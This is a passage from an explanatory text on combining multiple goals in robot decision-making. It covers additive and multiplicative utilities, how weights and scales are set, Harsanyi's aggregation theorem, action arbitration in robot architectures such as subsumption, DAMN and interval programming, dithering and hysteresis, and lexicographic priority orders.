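The fire department is an example of partial substitutes. In Panchal's slides the utility of each ladder truck's arrival runs from 0, for an immediate arrival, down to −1 for twenty minutes, and the combined utility is

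0.66u₁ + 0.19u₂ − 0.15u₁u₂

If the first truck arrives immediately, the second truck's utility has an effective weight of 0.19. If the first truck takes twenty minutes, that weight rises to 0.34 because the city is now relying on the second truck. If the two utilities were simply added, the weight would stay at 0.19 however long the first truck took.

With more than two goals, a single k imposes the same kind of interaction on all of them. A robot's parcel and battery may be complements while its two spare chargers are substitutes, and no single value of k can represent both. The fire department's function handles this by nesting formulas. One formula combines the ladder trucks, another combines the fire engines, and a third combines the two results, with a much stronger interaction.

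Another remedy is to add up groups of goals that overlap, for example

U = f(visit, hour) + g(noise, hour)

Fishburn worked out the lottery condition for generalized additive utility functions, and *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) uses them where a plain sum fails. In such a function, the hour can change both the value of a visit and the harm from noise, without a separate number for every combination of visit, noise and hour. The multiplicative form can't represent a visit that is welcome by day and unwelcome at night, because each of its factors is positive, so improving a goal never lowers the total.

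A sum may still be good enough. Keeney recommends the additive and multiplicative functions as the practical ones for about four or more goals, and considers them reasonable approximations when the conditions don't hold exactly. Both require the same information from the user, a utility function and a constant for each goal, so the multiplicative form adds little work for a robot's designer beyond solving for k.

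### What a weight measures

The constant kᵢ is the utility of an outcome in which goal i is at its best level and every other goal is at its worst. The hospital's weight of 0.4 for the parcel means that delivering the parcel with an empty battery is as good as a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of achieving both goals and a 60 per cent chance of achieving neither. A weight therefore measures the importance of moving a goal from its worst level to its best, so the battery's weight cannot be set until someone specifies its worst and best charge levels.

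A designer can set the rate of exchange between two goals by asking the user for two equally good improvements from the worst level, one for each goal. The ratio of the weights then follows from the utilities of those improvements, as *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013) explains. Suppose delivering the parcel is as good as charging the battery from empty to 80 per cent, and the battery's utility equals its charge. Then the parcel's weight is 0.8 times the battery's.

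Abbas points out that a function that adds weighted quantities has the same rate of exchange everywhere. In many problems, the rate varies. In the fire department example, the answers allow the second truck to be 2.3 minutes slower for each minute saved on the first when the first takes about three minutes, but only 1.8 minutes slower when the first takes about two. A sum can still produce changing rates like these if each goal has a curved utility function.

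The larger apple basket changed how much charge an apple was worth, and changing a range can also reverse a robot's choice. Suppose the hospital robot can take a steep route, which takes 10 minutes and uses 20 per cent of its battery, or a flat one, which takes 14 minutes and uses 10 per cent. It scores time and battery use from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and gives each a weight of 0.5. The designer first sets the time range at 0 to 60 minutes, then shortens it to 0 to 30 after noticing that no delivery takes more than half an hour.

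| How the robot scales the two goals | Steep route | Flat route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 minutes, 0 to 100% of the battery | 0.817 | 0.833 |
| 0 to 30 minutes, 0 to 100% of the battery | 0.733 | 0.717 |
| Worst to best of these two routes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, with a third route of 30 minutes and 12% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The same, with a third route of 11 minutes and 50% | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Shortening the range switches the choice from the flat route to the steep one, because a minute is now worth 3.3 percentage points of charge instead of 1.7. To keep the old rate, the designer would have to cut the weight on time to one third and raise the weight on battery to two thirds.

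In the last three rows, the robot sets each range from the options in front of it. This method is appealing in an unfamiliar place because it needs no fixed limits, but it makes the robot's choice between two routes depend on a third that it would never take. Adding a route of 30 minutes and 12 per cent, which is worse than the flat route in both respects, makes the flat route win. Adding a route of 11 minutes and 50 per cent, which is worse than the steep route in both respects, makes the steep route win.

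The robot could instead divide each quantity by its standard deviation, the typical spread of its past values. If delivery times usually vary by 2 minutes and battery use by 10 percentage points, saving 4 minutes counts for twice as much as saving 10 points, so the robot takes the steep route. After a month of building work in which delivery times vary by 8 minutes, saving 4 minutes counts for only half as much as saving 10 points, so the robot takes the flat route. Its choice changes because its past delivery times are more spread out, even though a minute may matter as much to the patients as before.

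Fixed reference levels that mean something to the user avoid both problems. Examples are "delivered when the ward expects it" and "so late that the ward sends someone else". The user sets the weights for the step between those levels, and the designer must adjust the weights if the levels change. This takes more work at the start, but it is the safest of these methods for a robot that will keep encountering new options.

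No choice of scale corrects for counting the same thing twice. Abbas gives the example of a house buyer who cares about total cost. The total already includes maintenance, so the buyer shouldn't value maintenance separately. Similarly, if battery charge matters only because it lets the robot make deliveries, and the robot already plans its future deliveries, a separate weight on charge counts those deliveries twice.

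### Minimum, product and diminishing returns

When utilities are added, a high score on one goal can make up for a low score on another, however low. Several other formulas make this harder. The table below compares an option that scores 0.5 on each of two goals with three options whose scores are uneven.

| Scores on the two goals | Sum | Sum of square roots | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
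| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 and 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 and 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.47 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 and 0.30 | 1.30 | 1.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

All three uneven options score higher than the balanced one on the sum of the utilities. Only the last two score higher on the sum of their square roots, and only the last scores higher on the product. The balanced option scores highest on the minimum.

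The minimum suits goals where failure at any one means failure overall. Suppose a rescue robot crossing rubble scores its charge, radio link and stability. One path scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores 0.6 on all three. The first path has the higher sum, 1.9 to 1.8, although it leaves the robot close to toppling over. The second has the higher minimum. But the minimum is useless for a cleaning robot in a house with one locked room. That room scores 0 whatever the robot does, so cleaning the other rooms never raises the overall score. Using the minimum also requires equal scores to mean equal satisfaction, since the robot compares the levels of different goals directly.

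Multiplying the scores is exactly right when they are the probabilities of independent steps that must all succeed. If one way of moving a glass has a 90 per cent chance of a good grip and a 20 per cent chance of a safe landing, it works 18 per cent of the time. A method with a 50 per cent chance at each step works 25 per cent of the time, but adding the scores ranks the first method higher.

Multiplying utilities also has an advantage over adding them when units change. *K-Regret Queries Using Multiplicative Utility Functions* (2016) shows that rescaling one dimension of a weighted product multiplies every option's total by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. However, moving a dimension's zero point can change the ranking, and negative scores can produce nonsensical results. For example, if a robot scores −0.5 for bumping into the furniture and −0.5 for waking the baby, multiplying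 the scores gives it +0.25 for doing both, while adding them gives it −1.

The square root is a *concave* function, one that rises more and more slowly, so improving a poorly served goal adds more to the total than improving a well-served one by the same amount. Suppose a care robot can either give one resident all the help she wants and another none, or give each of them half. The sum of the scores is 1 either way, but the sum of the square roots is 1 for the first plan and about 1.41 for the second. Unlike the minimum, the sum of the square roots still increases when the robot helps the better-served resident more and can do nothing more for the other.

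The same formula fails for a robot with two parcels to deliver if each score is the fraction of the route that parcel has travelled. Leaving both parcels halfway scores 1.41 and delivering only one scores 1, even though nobody wants a parcel left halfway. A plain sum is also wrong here, but less so, because both outcomes would score 1.

If the hospital robot adds the square roots of its separate goals' utilities, it remains indifferent between its two lotteries, because the result is still a sum. If it takes the square root of the total instead, it prefers "exactly one", with an expected utility of 1, to "both or neither", with 0.71. The product and the minimum reverse this preference, giving "both or neither" an expected utility of 0.5 and "exactly one" 0. The multiplicative form can represent preferences between those of the sum and the product, depending on its constants. With a constant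 of 0.05 for each of two goals, the product u₁u₂ contributes nine tenths of the total utility when both goals are fully achieved.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding people's utilities

When a robot serves several people rather than a single user, a result in welfare economics gives a different reason for adding utilities. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, argued that a judgement about the good of a society should be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. He later called the assumptions behind this result "almost trivial", in a passage that Mongin (1994) quotes.

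Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to artificial agents, such as a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob. It needs four premises:

1. Alice's and Bob's preferences between lotteries each satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
2. The robot's preferences satisfy them too.
3. If Alice and Bob are both indifferent between two lotteries, so is the robot. Economists call this Pareto indifference.
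4. All three use the same probabilities.

The robot's utility must then have the form

U = c + w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are Alice's and Bob's utilities, and the constant c and the weights are the same in every situation.

An example shows why other formulas fail. Suppose the robot has a free afternoon to divide between Alice and Bob. The whole afternoon is worth 1 to either person, half is worth 0.5 and none is worth 0. Each is therefore indifferent between half the afternoon for certain and a fair coin toss to decide which of them gets all of it. By the third premise, the robot must be indifferent too. But if it adds the square roots of their utilities, sharing scores 1.41 and the coin toss scores 1, which breaks the premise. Any other curved formula would also break it. Pitis makes the general point that if a robot applies a curved function to people's utilities before adding them,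 then either the people's original utilities or the robot's total can't be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

The first premise conflicts with how people actually choose. Many would pay more to raise a chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent than from 50 to 51, although both steps add the same expected utility. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, addresses this by taking each ranking to describe what is better for the person, which may differ from what they would choose. Consistency is easier to defend on that reading, but somebody has to judge what is better for Alice. Ordinary ratings don't automatically satisfy the premise either, since a user who rates three apples at 0.6 has not necessarily agreed to exchange them for a 60 per cent chance of a full basket.

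Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967. If Alice's and Bob's utilities have equal weights, the total is the same whether the robot gives the afternoon to Alice, gives it to Bob or tosses a coin for it. But the coin toss seems fairer, because it gives both of them a chance. A robot that strictly preferred the toss would violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. One reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. If Bob minds being passed over more than he minds losing a fair draw, these are two different outcomes with different utilities for him, and the sum can favour the coin. Another reply is that a robot with a basic preference for tossing would have a reason to toss again once the coin had come down for Alice.

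The strongest objection to the third premise concerns equality. One coin toss gives both Alice and Bob what they want or gives it to neither, while another satisfies exactly one of them. Each has an even chance in both tosses, so each is indifferent between them, and under the premise the robot must be too. Somebody who thinks equality matters in itself will prefer the first toss, because it always leaves Alice and Bob equally well off. A defender can reply that if Alice dislikes doing better than Bob, her utility already reflects this and she isn't indifferent. But an egalitarian who objects to inequality even when nobody minds it still has to reject the premise.

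These are the hospital robot's two lotteries again, with people in place of goals. Pareto indifference replaces additive independence as the premise that allows adding, but its justification is different. If neither Alice nor Bob cares which lottery they get, the robot may have no one to please by choosing one over the other. A parcel and a battery have no preferences, and the hospital that cares about both may well want them to succeed together. Pitis also applies Harsanyi's theorem to the competing interests of a single person, but in that case Pareto indifference must be checked with the same lottery test as any other sum. The theorem therefore supports adding utilities across people more than across one person's goals.

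Pareto indifference also leaves the sign of the weights open. Pitis notes that if everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, the robot may give the sociopath a negative weight and do the opposite of what that person wants. Greaves uses the stronger premise that an option is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, which makes every weight positive. The stronger premise matters when a robot has few options and many users. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* shows that if people's preferences are diverse enough, any consistent preference over a menu is some weighted sum of theirs, so the weaker premise rules nothing out. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the Pareto condition nearly holds, the result is nearly a weighted sum.

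The premise that people assign the same probabilities to events is perhaps the most doubtful one for a household robot. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of rain and Bob thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. They might agree that Alice gets the robot if it rains and Bob gets it if it stays dry, since each sees a 90 per cent chance of getting it. Critch and Russell (2017) proved in *Servant of Many Masters* that a robot can't honour such agreements with fixed weights. It must shift weight towards the person whose beliefs fit its observations better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and it rains, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's.

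Pitis replies that the robot should use one set of probabilities for everyone, such as its own. If its forecast gives an even chance of rain, Alice and Bob are equally likely to get the robot, so their bet is no better than a coin toss. When the robot is better informed than its users, following their bets can leave them worse off. But if the robot uses one set of probabilities, it has to disregard something both users want. More generally, Mongin and Pivato (2018) say that a society can respect unanimous preferences both before and after the facts are known when everyone faces known risks, but not when people have to form their own probabilities.

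Even with all four premises, the theorem doesn't determine how much each person counts. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged, just as with the apples. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) concludes that equal weights have no special standing unless the size of a person's utilities means something in itself. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights by adding further conditions. Harsanyi thought that without enough factual information about the people concerned, the weights would rest on personal value judgements.

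The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a related objection, that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility may not measure well-being at all. Suppose the robot has only half an hour to spare, and Alice and Bob would each like an hour. Bob would give up a certain half-hour only for a 90 per cent chance of the full hour, so the half-hour has a utility of 0.9 for him. Alice would accept a 50 per cent chance, so its utility for her is 0.5. If the robot weights their utilities equally, it helps Bob, perhaps only because he dislikes gambling.

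Greaves answers that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't refer to one exact quantity, so Harsanyi was free to make the idea precise in this way. This supports Harsanyi's use of the word "utilitarianism", but Alice could still reasonably ask why Bob should get the half-hour because he is cautious.

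## Choosing one goal or blending several

A utility function ranks situations, but a robot has to pick a next action, and its goals often call for different ones. *Arbitration* is any procedure that decides which goal, or which mixture of goals, governs that action. Suppose the kitchen robot is low on charge, its owner wants more apples in the basket, and a sofa stands straight ahead. The best way to the apples is past the sofa on the left, and the best way to the charger is past it on the right. The robot could settle the matter in any of these ways:

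- Selection: it picks one goal, such as charging, and does whatever is best for that goal.
- Command averaging: each goal proposes one command, such as a steering angle, and the robot carries out the weighted average.
- Adding utilities: each goal rates every possible action, and the robot takes the action with the highest weighted total.

Roboticists often give each goal its own piece of control software, called a *behaviour*. The robot can then select one behaviour, average the commands from several, or add up the scores they give to each possible command. These procedures require different amounts of information from each behaviour. Selecting requires a measure of how much its goal matters now, averaging requires the command it rates best, and adding requires its score for every possible command.

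### Selecting one goal

The simplest way to choose one goal is to fix an order in advance. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a layered robot controller, called a *subsumption architecture*. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching objects. The next makes it wander, and the one above that makes it head for distant places that look reachable. Further layers would build maps, notice changes and carry out plans. A higher layer can replace signals inside a lower one, which keeps running without any information about the layer above. If the higher layer fails to produce a result in time, the robot falls back on the simpler behaviour.

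This design let Brooks debug the bottom layer thoroughly and then leave it alone. It also means that the wiring determines which goal takes priority. If a layer for fetching apples overrides one for recharging, it does so whether the battery is at 80 per cent or 3 per cent, unless the designer builds a battery check into the fetching layer.

A robot also can't always serve one goal at a time. Brooks gives the example of a robot inspecting a railway line. When a train approaches, getting off the track matters more than inspecting the last ten ties, but the robot still has to keep its balance as it moves. Even his avoidance module does some blending. It treats each object the sonar detects as a repulsive force, adds these forces to a pull towards the desired heading, and steers in the resulting direction.

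*Winner-take-all* selection replaces the fixed order with a contest. The robot computes a score for each goal or action from its needs and surroundings, and the highest score takes full control. The Baxter robot that assembled parts and switched on its own lamp worked this way. So did a small Lego robot that Girard, Cuzin and colleagues (2003), in *A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection*, placed in an arena with dark "feeding" tiles and bright "digesting" tiles. Away from walls and bright tiles, its score for feeding was

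3 × darkness × (1 − stored food)

with both quantities between 0 and 1. On the darkest spot with its store 30 per cent full, the robot scored feeding at 2.1. On a grey tile the score was zero, however empty the store. Multiplying the two quantities stops the robot from trying to feed where there is no food, which could happen if it added them.

For purposes that a robot can't pursue at the same time, Baldassarre and colleagues suggest either a rigid order or a random choice with a bias towards the more important purposes. (They reserve the weighted sum for purposes that are compatible.) The random choice uses a formula called the *softmax*:

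Prob(i) = exp(β wᵢuᵢ) / [exp(β w₁u₁) + … + exp(β wₘuₘ)]

Here wᵢ is the priority weight of purpose i, uᵢ is its current utility, and β controls how strongly the choice favours the highest-scoring purpose. At β = 0 every purpose is equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows the rule approaches winner-take-all.

Take the robot that visits a person by day, with weights of 5 on the visit and 2 on energy. Its battery is at 10 per cent, so the visit offers a utility of 1 and the charger 0.9. The weighted utilities are 5 and 1.8. With β = 1, the chance of choosing the visit is

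e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹·⁸) = 148.4 / (148.4 + 6.0)

or about 96 per cent. With β = 0.2, the exponents shrink to 1 and 0.36, and the chance drops to about 65.5 per cent. The robot that always took the higher of these two scores never recharged by day. This one sometimes will, although only by luck.

Baldassarre and colleagues call β a temperature, although raising it makes the choice less random, the opposite of what a higher temperature normally does. A more serious problem is that the effect of β can't be separated from the scale of the utilities, because only their product enters the formula. Multiplying every utility by five at β = 0.2 brings the chance of a visit back to 96 per cent. Such scaling makes no difference to a robot that always takes the highest score, but under the softmax, a designer who rates situations from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 makes an erratic robot almost perfectly predictable.

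A purpose with a utility of zero can still be chosen, because exp(0) is 1. If the visiting robot had ten other purposes whose current utility was zero, it would choose one of them about 6 per cent of the time at β = 1 and about 71 per cent of the time at β = 0.2. The designer should remove such purposes before the draw. "Current utility" also has to mean what the robot would gain by pursuing a purpose, not how well that purpose is already met. If the battery's utility is its charge, as in the kitchen example, the softmax is most likely to send the robot to the charger when the battery is full.

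Every form of selection ignores the goals it doesn't select. Suppose there is one charger in the hall and another, ten centimetres further away, beside the table with the apples. A robot that has selected charging goes to the hall. A lexicographic order would also send it there, because a lower goal only breaks exact ties. Most people would go to the charger beside the table, since it is only slightly further.

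### Averaging the commands

Averaging steering commands takes very little computation and gives every goal some influence, but it can steer the robot into an obstacle that each behaviour alone would avoid. In front of the sofa, the apple behaviour's command is 30 degrees left and the charging behaviour's is 30 degrees right. With equal weights the average is zero, and the robot drives into the sofa. Giving the apples twice the weight changes the command to 10 degrees left, and the robot probably hits the armrest.

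A behaviour's preferred command gives no information about how it rates the alternatives. *A Method for Protocol-Based Collision Avoidance between Autonomous Marine Surface Craft* (Benjamin, Leonard and colleagues, 2006) compares two cases in which each behaviour keeps the same preferred command. In one, each behaviour rates the actions in between almost as highly, so the average is a sensible compromise. In the other, both behaviours rate the middle poorly, but a robot that averages the preferred commands still issues the same command as in the first case.

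A little algebra shows when averaging is safe. Suppose each behaviour's utility falls with the square of the distance from its favourite command aᵢ:

uᵢ(a) = 1 − c(a − aᵢ)²

with the same constant c for all of them. Setting the slope of the weighted sum to zero gives

a = (w₁a₁ + … + wₘaₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

which is the weighted average. On an open floor, where a small error in heading costs little and a large one costs a lot, averaging and adding utilities can therefore agree exactly. The sofa breaks the assumption, because utility dips in the middle and rises again on the far side.

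### Adding utilities over the possible actions

If each behaviour rates a range of headings, the robot can see the dip. In this example the ratings reflect where each heading would lead, and both goals have a weight of 1:

| Heading | Apples | Charger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° left | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 15° left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Straight ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15° right | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
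| 30° right | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The robot passes on the right. If the weight on the apples rises to 2, the left side scores higher, 2.3 to 1.9. The robot avoids the sofa with either set of weights. On an open floor, the same procedure would choose the compromise in the middle, so the designer doesn't have to sort the goals into compatible and incompatible ones first. This helps because compatibility depends on the place and the time allowed. The robot can't both charge and fetch apples in the next minute, but it can in the next hour, and the two goals may not conflict at all if the charger is beside the table.

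Robots were choosing actions this way by the 1990s. *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, in which behaviours vote on possible actions and an arbiter picks the winner instead of averaging commands. For steering, each behaviour gave every available turn a number between −1 and +1. A behaviour for avoiding obstacles voted strongly against turns that led to an immediate crash and less strongly against near misses. The arbiter multiplied each vote by its behaviour's weight and added up the results for each turn.

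The architecture ran on Carnegie Mellon University's self-driving Navlab vehicles, and the weights needed little tuning. Vehicles reached their goals and avoided obstacles with weights of 0.75 on avoidance and 0.25 on the goal, and also with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This fits the table above, where quite different weights still keep the robot away from the middle.

Rating every action takes time, though, and the number of actions multiplies with each quantity the robot controls. Benjamin and colleagues point out that Rosenblatt's system reduced this work by choosing the heading first and the speed afterwards. This can miss the best combination. Suppose a boat could cross ahead of a ship safely at full speed but would hit it at low speed. If the boat is moving slowly when the system picks a heading, the system predicts a collision and rejects crossing ahead, without evaluating turning and accelerating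 together.

*The Interval Programming Model for Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Benjamin, 2004) describes a faster way to search over all the controls at once. Each behaviour divides the possible headings and speeds into rectangular pieces and approximates its utility within each piece by a linear formula. Where one behaviour's piece overlaps another's, the program adds the two formulas. The sum is also linear, so its highest value in the overlap is at a corner, and the program can find it with a single calculation instead of checking every action inside.

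With three behaviours and 600 pieces each, there are 216 million combinations. In most of them the pieces don't overlap, and the program discards these early. It can also discard a group of combinations if their best possible total is below the best total found so far. The method always finds the best action for the approximate functions, so the only error comes from the approximation. The functions can have any number of peaks and dips, as the sofa requires.

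Benjamin and colleagues used the method to make two robotic kayaks follow the international rules for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs). One behaviour rated headings and speeds by how directly they led to the next waypoint. Others rated them by how close the other boat would come, with extra credit for manoeuvres preferred under the rules, such as turning to starboard (right) when two boats meet head-on. The software scaled all the functions to a common range before applying the weights, and solved a new problem four times a second on a 600-megahertz computer.

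In a head-on test, the kayak with the collision rules turned to starboard, passed the other and went back to its course. In a crossing test, the kayak that had to give way slowed down instead of turning, because its waypoint behaviour penalised detours but not delay. A robot that averaged its behaviours' preferred actions could not have distinguished detours from delay, because it would have had only the waypoint behaviour's preferred heading and speed. The tests involved two boats that radioed their positions to each other, and the researchers said the tests were not enough to call the system compliant with the rules.

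### Rescue boats on a river

Interval programming is still in use. *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025) applies it to teams of robots, with a weighted sum over whichever behaviours are active. In July 2026, Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, combined a weighted sum of this kind with learning. Their small uncrewed boats had to reach simulated swimmers scattered over an area of 100 by 60 metres. Each boat chose a heading and a speed by adding the weighted utilities of three behaviours:

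- Rescue, which a neural network controlled.
- Collision rules, based on COLREGs and applied to each nearby boat.
- Staying in bounds, which became active near the edge of the area.

The researchers found the networks by *coevolution*. They kept a separate population of 50 networks for each boat, assembled teams from these populations, and tested the teams in simulated missions. They then discarded weak networks and made slightly altered copies of the better ones. Part of a network's score was the number of swimmers the team rescued minus the number it would have rescued without that boat. If two boats reached the same swimmer, neither got credit, which encouraged them to spread out. Over training, the four-boat team went from rescuing about 7 of 20 swimmers to about 17.

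Evolution set the connections inside the networks, but not the weights on the three behaviours. For the boats on the water, the researchers fixed those weights before training and left them unchanged. The paper doesn't give their values.

The sum is limited because a network outputs only one heading and one speed, which the software turns into a utility function with peaks at those values. The ratings of other headings and speeds come from the shape of the peaks, not from what the network has learned about them. If passing a boat on the left or the right would be equally good for the rescue, the function can't represent that.

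The outdoor trials took place on a river. An additional safety filter could override the chosen command to prevent an imminent collision. The researchers compared the evolved behaviour with a hand-written one that steered towards the centre of the swimmers it detected. Three trials used eight boats and 40 swimmers. Two more used four boats and 20 swimmers, each run with and without a boat whose human driver broke the right-of-way rules and got in the way on purpose. The table adds up or averages the published results:

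| | Eight boats: hand-written | Eight boats: evolved | Four boats: hand-written | Four boats: evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmers reached in 300 seconds | 115 of 120 | 111 of 120 | 76 of 80 | 73 of 80 |
| Average time to reach all (seconds) | 327 | 503 | 304 | 331 |
| Average total distance (metres) | 2,891 | 2,316 | 1,239 | 1,253 |
| Close encounters (under 8 m) | 8 | 12 | 14 | 6 |
| Near misses (under 4 m) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
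| Boats that left the area | 6 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

Gonzalez and colleagues see no clear winner on rescues or speed. Their judgement on speed seems generous to the evolved behaviour, which took longer to reach all 40 swimmers in every eight-boat trial. Its advantage in those trials was that its boats travelled about 20 per cent less in total. The researchers also attribute the evolved four-boat team's fewer close encounters to efficient movement, but that team travelled about as far as the other one. With so few trials, chance could account for most of these differences.

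Nearly half of the evolved boats in the eight-boat trials left the area because the rescue behaviour sometimes outweighed the one for staying in bounds, which produced wide turns near the edge. The researchers suggest giving more weight to staying in bounds. The boats also came within four metres of each other 11 times across all the trials, although the safety filter was designed to keep them 13 metres apart. River currents, which the filter's model left out, may be part of the reason.

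In a separate simulation, the researchers trained a new team of four boats over 100,000 missions with the collision rules switched off, then put it among eight other boats that moved at random while obeying the rules. Without retraining the team, they shifted weight from rescue to the collision rules in steps of 10 per cent and ran 50 missions at each setting. With the evolved behaviour, an operator could choose a setting that gave more rescues but also more near misses. The hand-written behaviour offered no such choice by 200 seconds into the mission, because one setting was then best on both measures. The evolved team also rescued more swimmers at any given number of near misses.

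The simulated traffic was better behaved than the human driver on the river, so the exact trade-off may not hold there. But the experiment shows that a weight is useful only if the behaviour it applies to can act differently when the weight changes.

### Dithering

A robot that chooses among its goals again at every moment may *dither*, which means switching between goals so rapidly that it finishes few of them. Suppose the charger and the apple table are ten metres apart, and the kitchen robot rates its needs for charge and for apples at 0.60 each. After a minute of charging, its need for charge falls to 0.58. Fetching apples now has the higher score, so the robot crosses the room, adds an apple, and goes back to charge for another minute.

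The softmax can be worse. If the visiting robot redraws its goal at every time step with β = 0.2, it changes goals on about 45 per cent of the steps. Adding utilities doesn't prevent rapid switching either. In front of the sofa, the totals for left and right were 1.3 and 1.4, and a little sensor noise could reverse their order several times a second. A robot that rapidly alternates between steering left and right travels roughly straight ahead, so it hits the sofa, as the averaging robot did. The collision rules for ships also discourage a series of small course changes, because other crews can't tell what the ship will do.

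The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which makes it harder to leave a goal than to stay with it. If the kitchen robot switches only when another need exceeds the current one by 0.2, it charges for about ten minutes before crossing the room and makes about a tenth as many trips. A related remedy is commitment, where the robot keeps a goal until it achieves it or some event gives it a reason to reconsider. A robot that uses the softmax can draw a goal once and then commit to it.

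Girard and colleagues tested a form of hysteresis on their Lego robot. They compared winner-take-all with a model of the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that may help animals select actions. In the model, feedback raises the score of the current action. When they added a grooming action that competed with feeding, the winner-take-all robot oscillated between the two on a dark tile, while the robot with feedback could finish feeding. In the basic task, the robot with feedback had its food store more than 95 per cent full for 25 per cent of the time, while the winner-take-all robot did so for less than 13 per cent of the time.

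Dithering was inefficient, but both robots survived every run. The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of persistence, because the researchers had tuned some of the other weights separately for each robot. Girard and colleagues note that persistence can be dangerous too, because a robot could die if feedback kept it trying to feed where there was no food. This is one reason they multiplied darkness by hunger.

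Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Flexible latching*, measured how much persistence is enough. Their simulated animals had to eat and drink to survive, and could groom each other and explore only when neither need was pressing. An animal started eating when its food level fell below 200. Without a *latch*, it stopped as soon as the level was back at 200. With a latch of 100, it continued to 300. The table shows how many of 5,000 time steps the average animal spent on each activity, leaving out travel:

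| Activity | No latch | Latch of 10 | Latch of 50 | Latch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 443 | 452 | 478 | 494 |
| Drinking | 443 | 452 | 479 | 498 |
| Grooming | 0 | 0 | 454 | 468 |
| Exploring | 0 | 0 | 1,414 | 2,037 |

The animals without a latch ate and drank almost as much as the others, but spent the rest of their time walking between food and water. A latch of 10 wasn't enough because the simulated world was too large. Each level fell by 0.1 per time step, so 10 extra units lasted 100 steps, while the longest trip took 212. An animal could be hungry again before it reached the water. A latch of 50 lasted 500 steps. The reserve a robot builds up at one goal should also last longer than the trip to the others and the work it does there.

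A latch that stays on after an interruption causes a different kind of waste. When Rohlfshagen and Bryson interrupted each meal and forced the animal to find food elsewhere, it would cross the world for the last few bites even if it was almost full. With five interruptions and a latch of 100, exploration fell from 2,037 steps to zero. They then let an interrupted animal reconsider its priorities whenever its level was above 200, and exploration recovered to 1,222 steps. This change took very little extra code, and more elaborate thresholds did no better.

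Some needs shouldn't have to wait for an interruption. Girard and colleagues point out that an animal feeding in a dangerous place does well to look up often. Similarly, the kitchen robot should respond to a child near its arm rather than finish charging first. In a harsher version of their simulation, Rohlfshagen and Bryson let hunger and thirst interrupt each other once either became critical. The death rate fell by more than half when animals faced two or three interruptions, but with one interruption, a few animals died, whereas none had died without this change.

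## Strict priority, thresholds and constraints

If the child's safety has a weight of 10, the kitchen robot loses 3 points by passing 70 centimetres from her. If that route also let the robot fill the basket, charge fully and open the drawer, it would gain 3.9 points, so it would take the route.

A designer who doesn't want the robot to give up any safety for gains on other goals can put the goals in a *lexicographic order*, with safety first. The robot first compares its options on the most important goal. It considers the second goal only if options tie on the first, and the third only if they tie on both. Dictionaries order words the same way. "Azure" comes before "baby" because of its first letter, whatever the other letters are.

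With this order, nobody has to decide how many apples a bruise is worth, and a user can add a tenth mission without checking whether ten missions together outweigh the child. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's own survival. According to the paper, there is generally no straightforward way to write a single reward function for such laws without sometimes giving the robot a reason to put a lesser goal first.

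Baldassarre and colleagues consider a "hard hierarchy" in which purposes such as safety must be satisfied before missions count. A robot would behave very differently depending on whether "satisfied" means as safe as possible or safe enough.

### Why no utility function fits

No utility function, weighted sum or otherwise, can represent a lexicographic order on two continuous goals. Gerard Debreu proved this in 1954, and Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives a short version of the proof. Suppose safety comes first and can take any value from 0 to 1, while the mission is either undone (0) or done (1). Suppose also that some function U ranks every combination correctly.

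1. At any level of safety s, it is better to have the mission done, so U(s, 1) is greater than U(s, 0). These two numbers mark the ends of an interval on the number line.
2. At any higher level of safety t, even an undone mission beats a done one at s, so U(t, 0) is greater than U(s, 1). The intervals for different levels of safety therefore never overlap.
3. Every interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers. Each level of safety therefore has a fraction of its own.
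4. There aren't enough fractions. It is possible to put all fractions in an endless list, but no list can contain every real number between 0 and 1. The function U therefore can't exist.

The mission needed only two levels for this proof. The difficulty comes entirely from the higher goal, which has too many levels.

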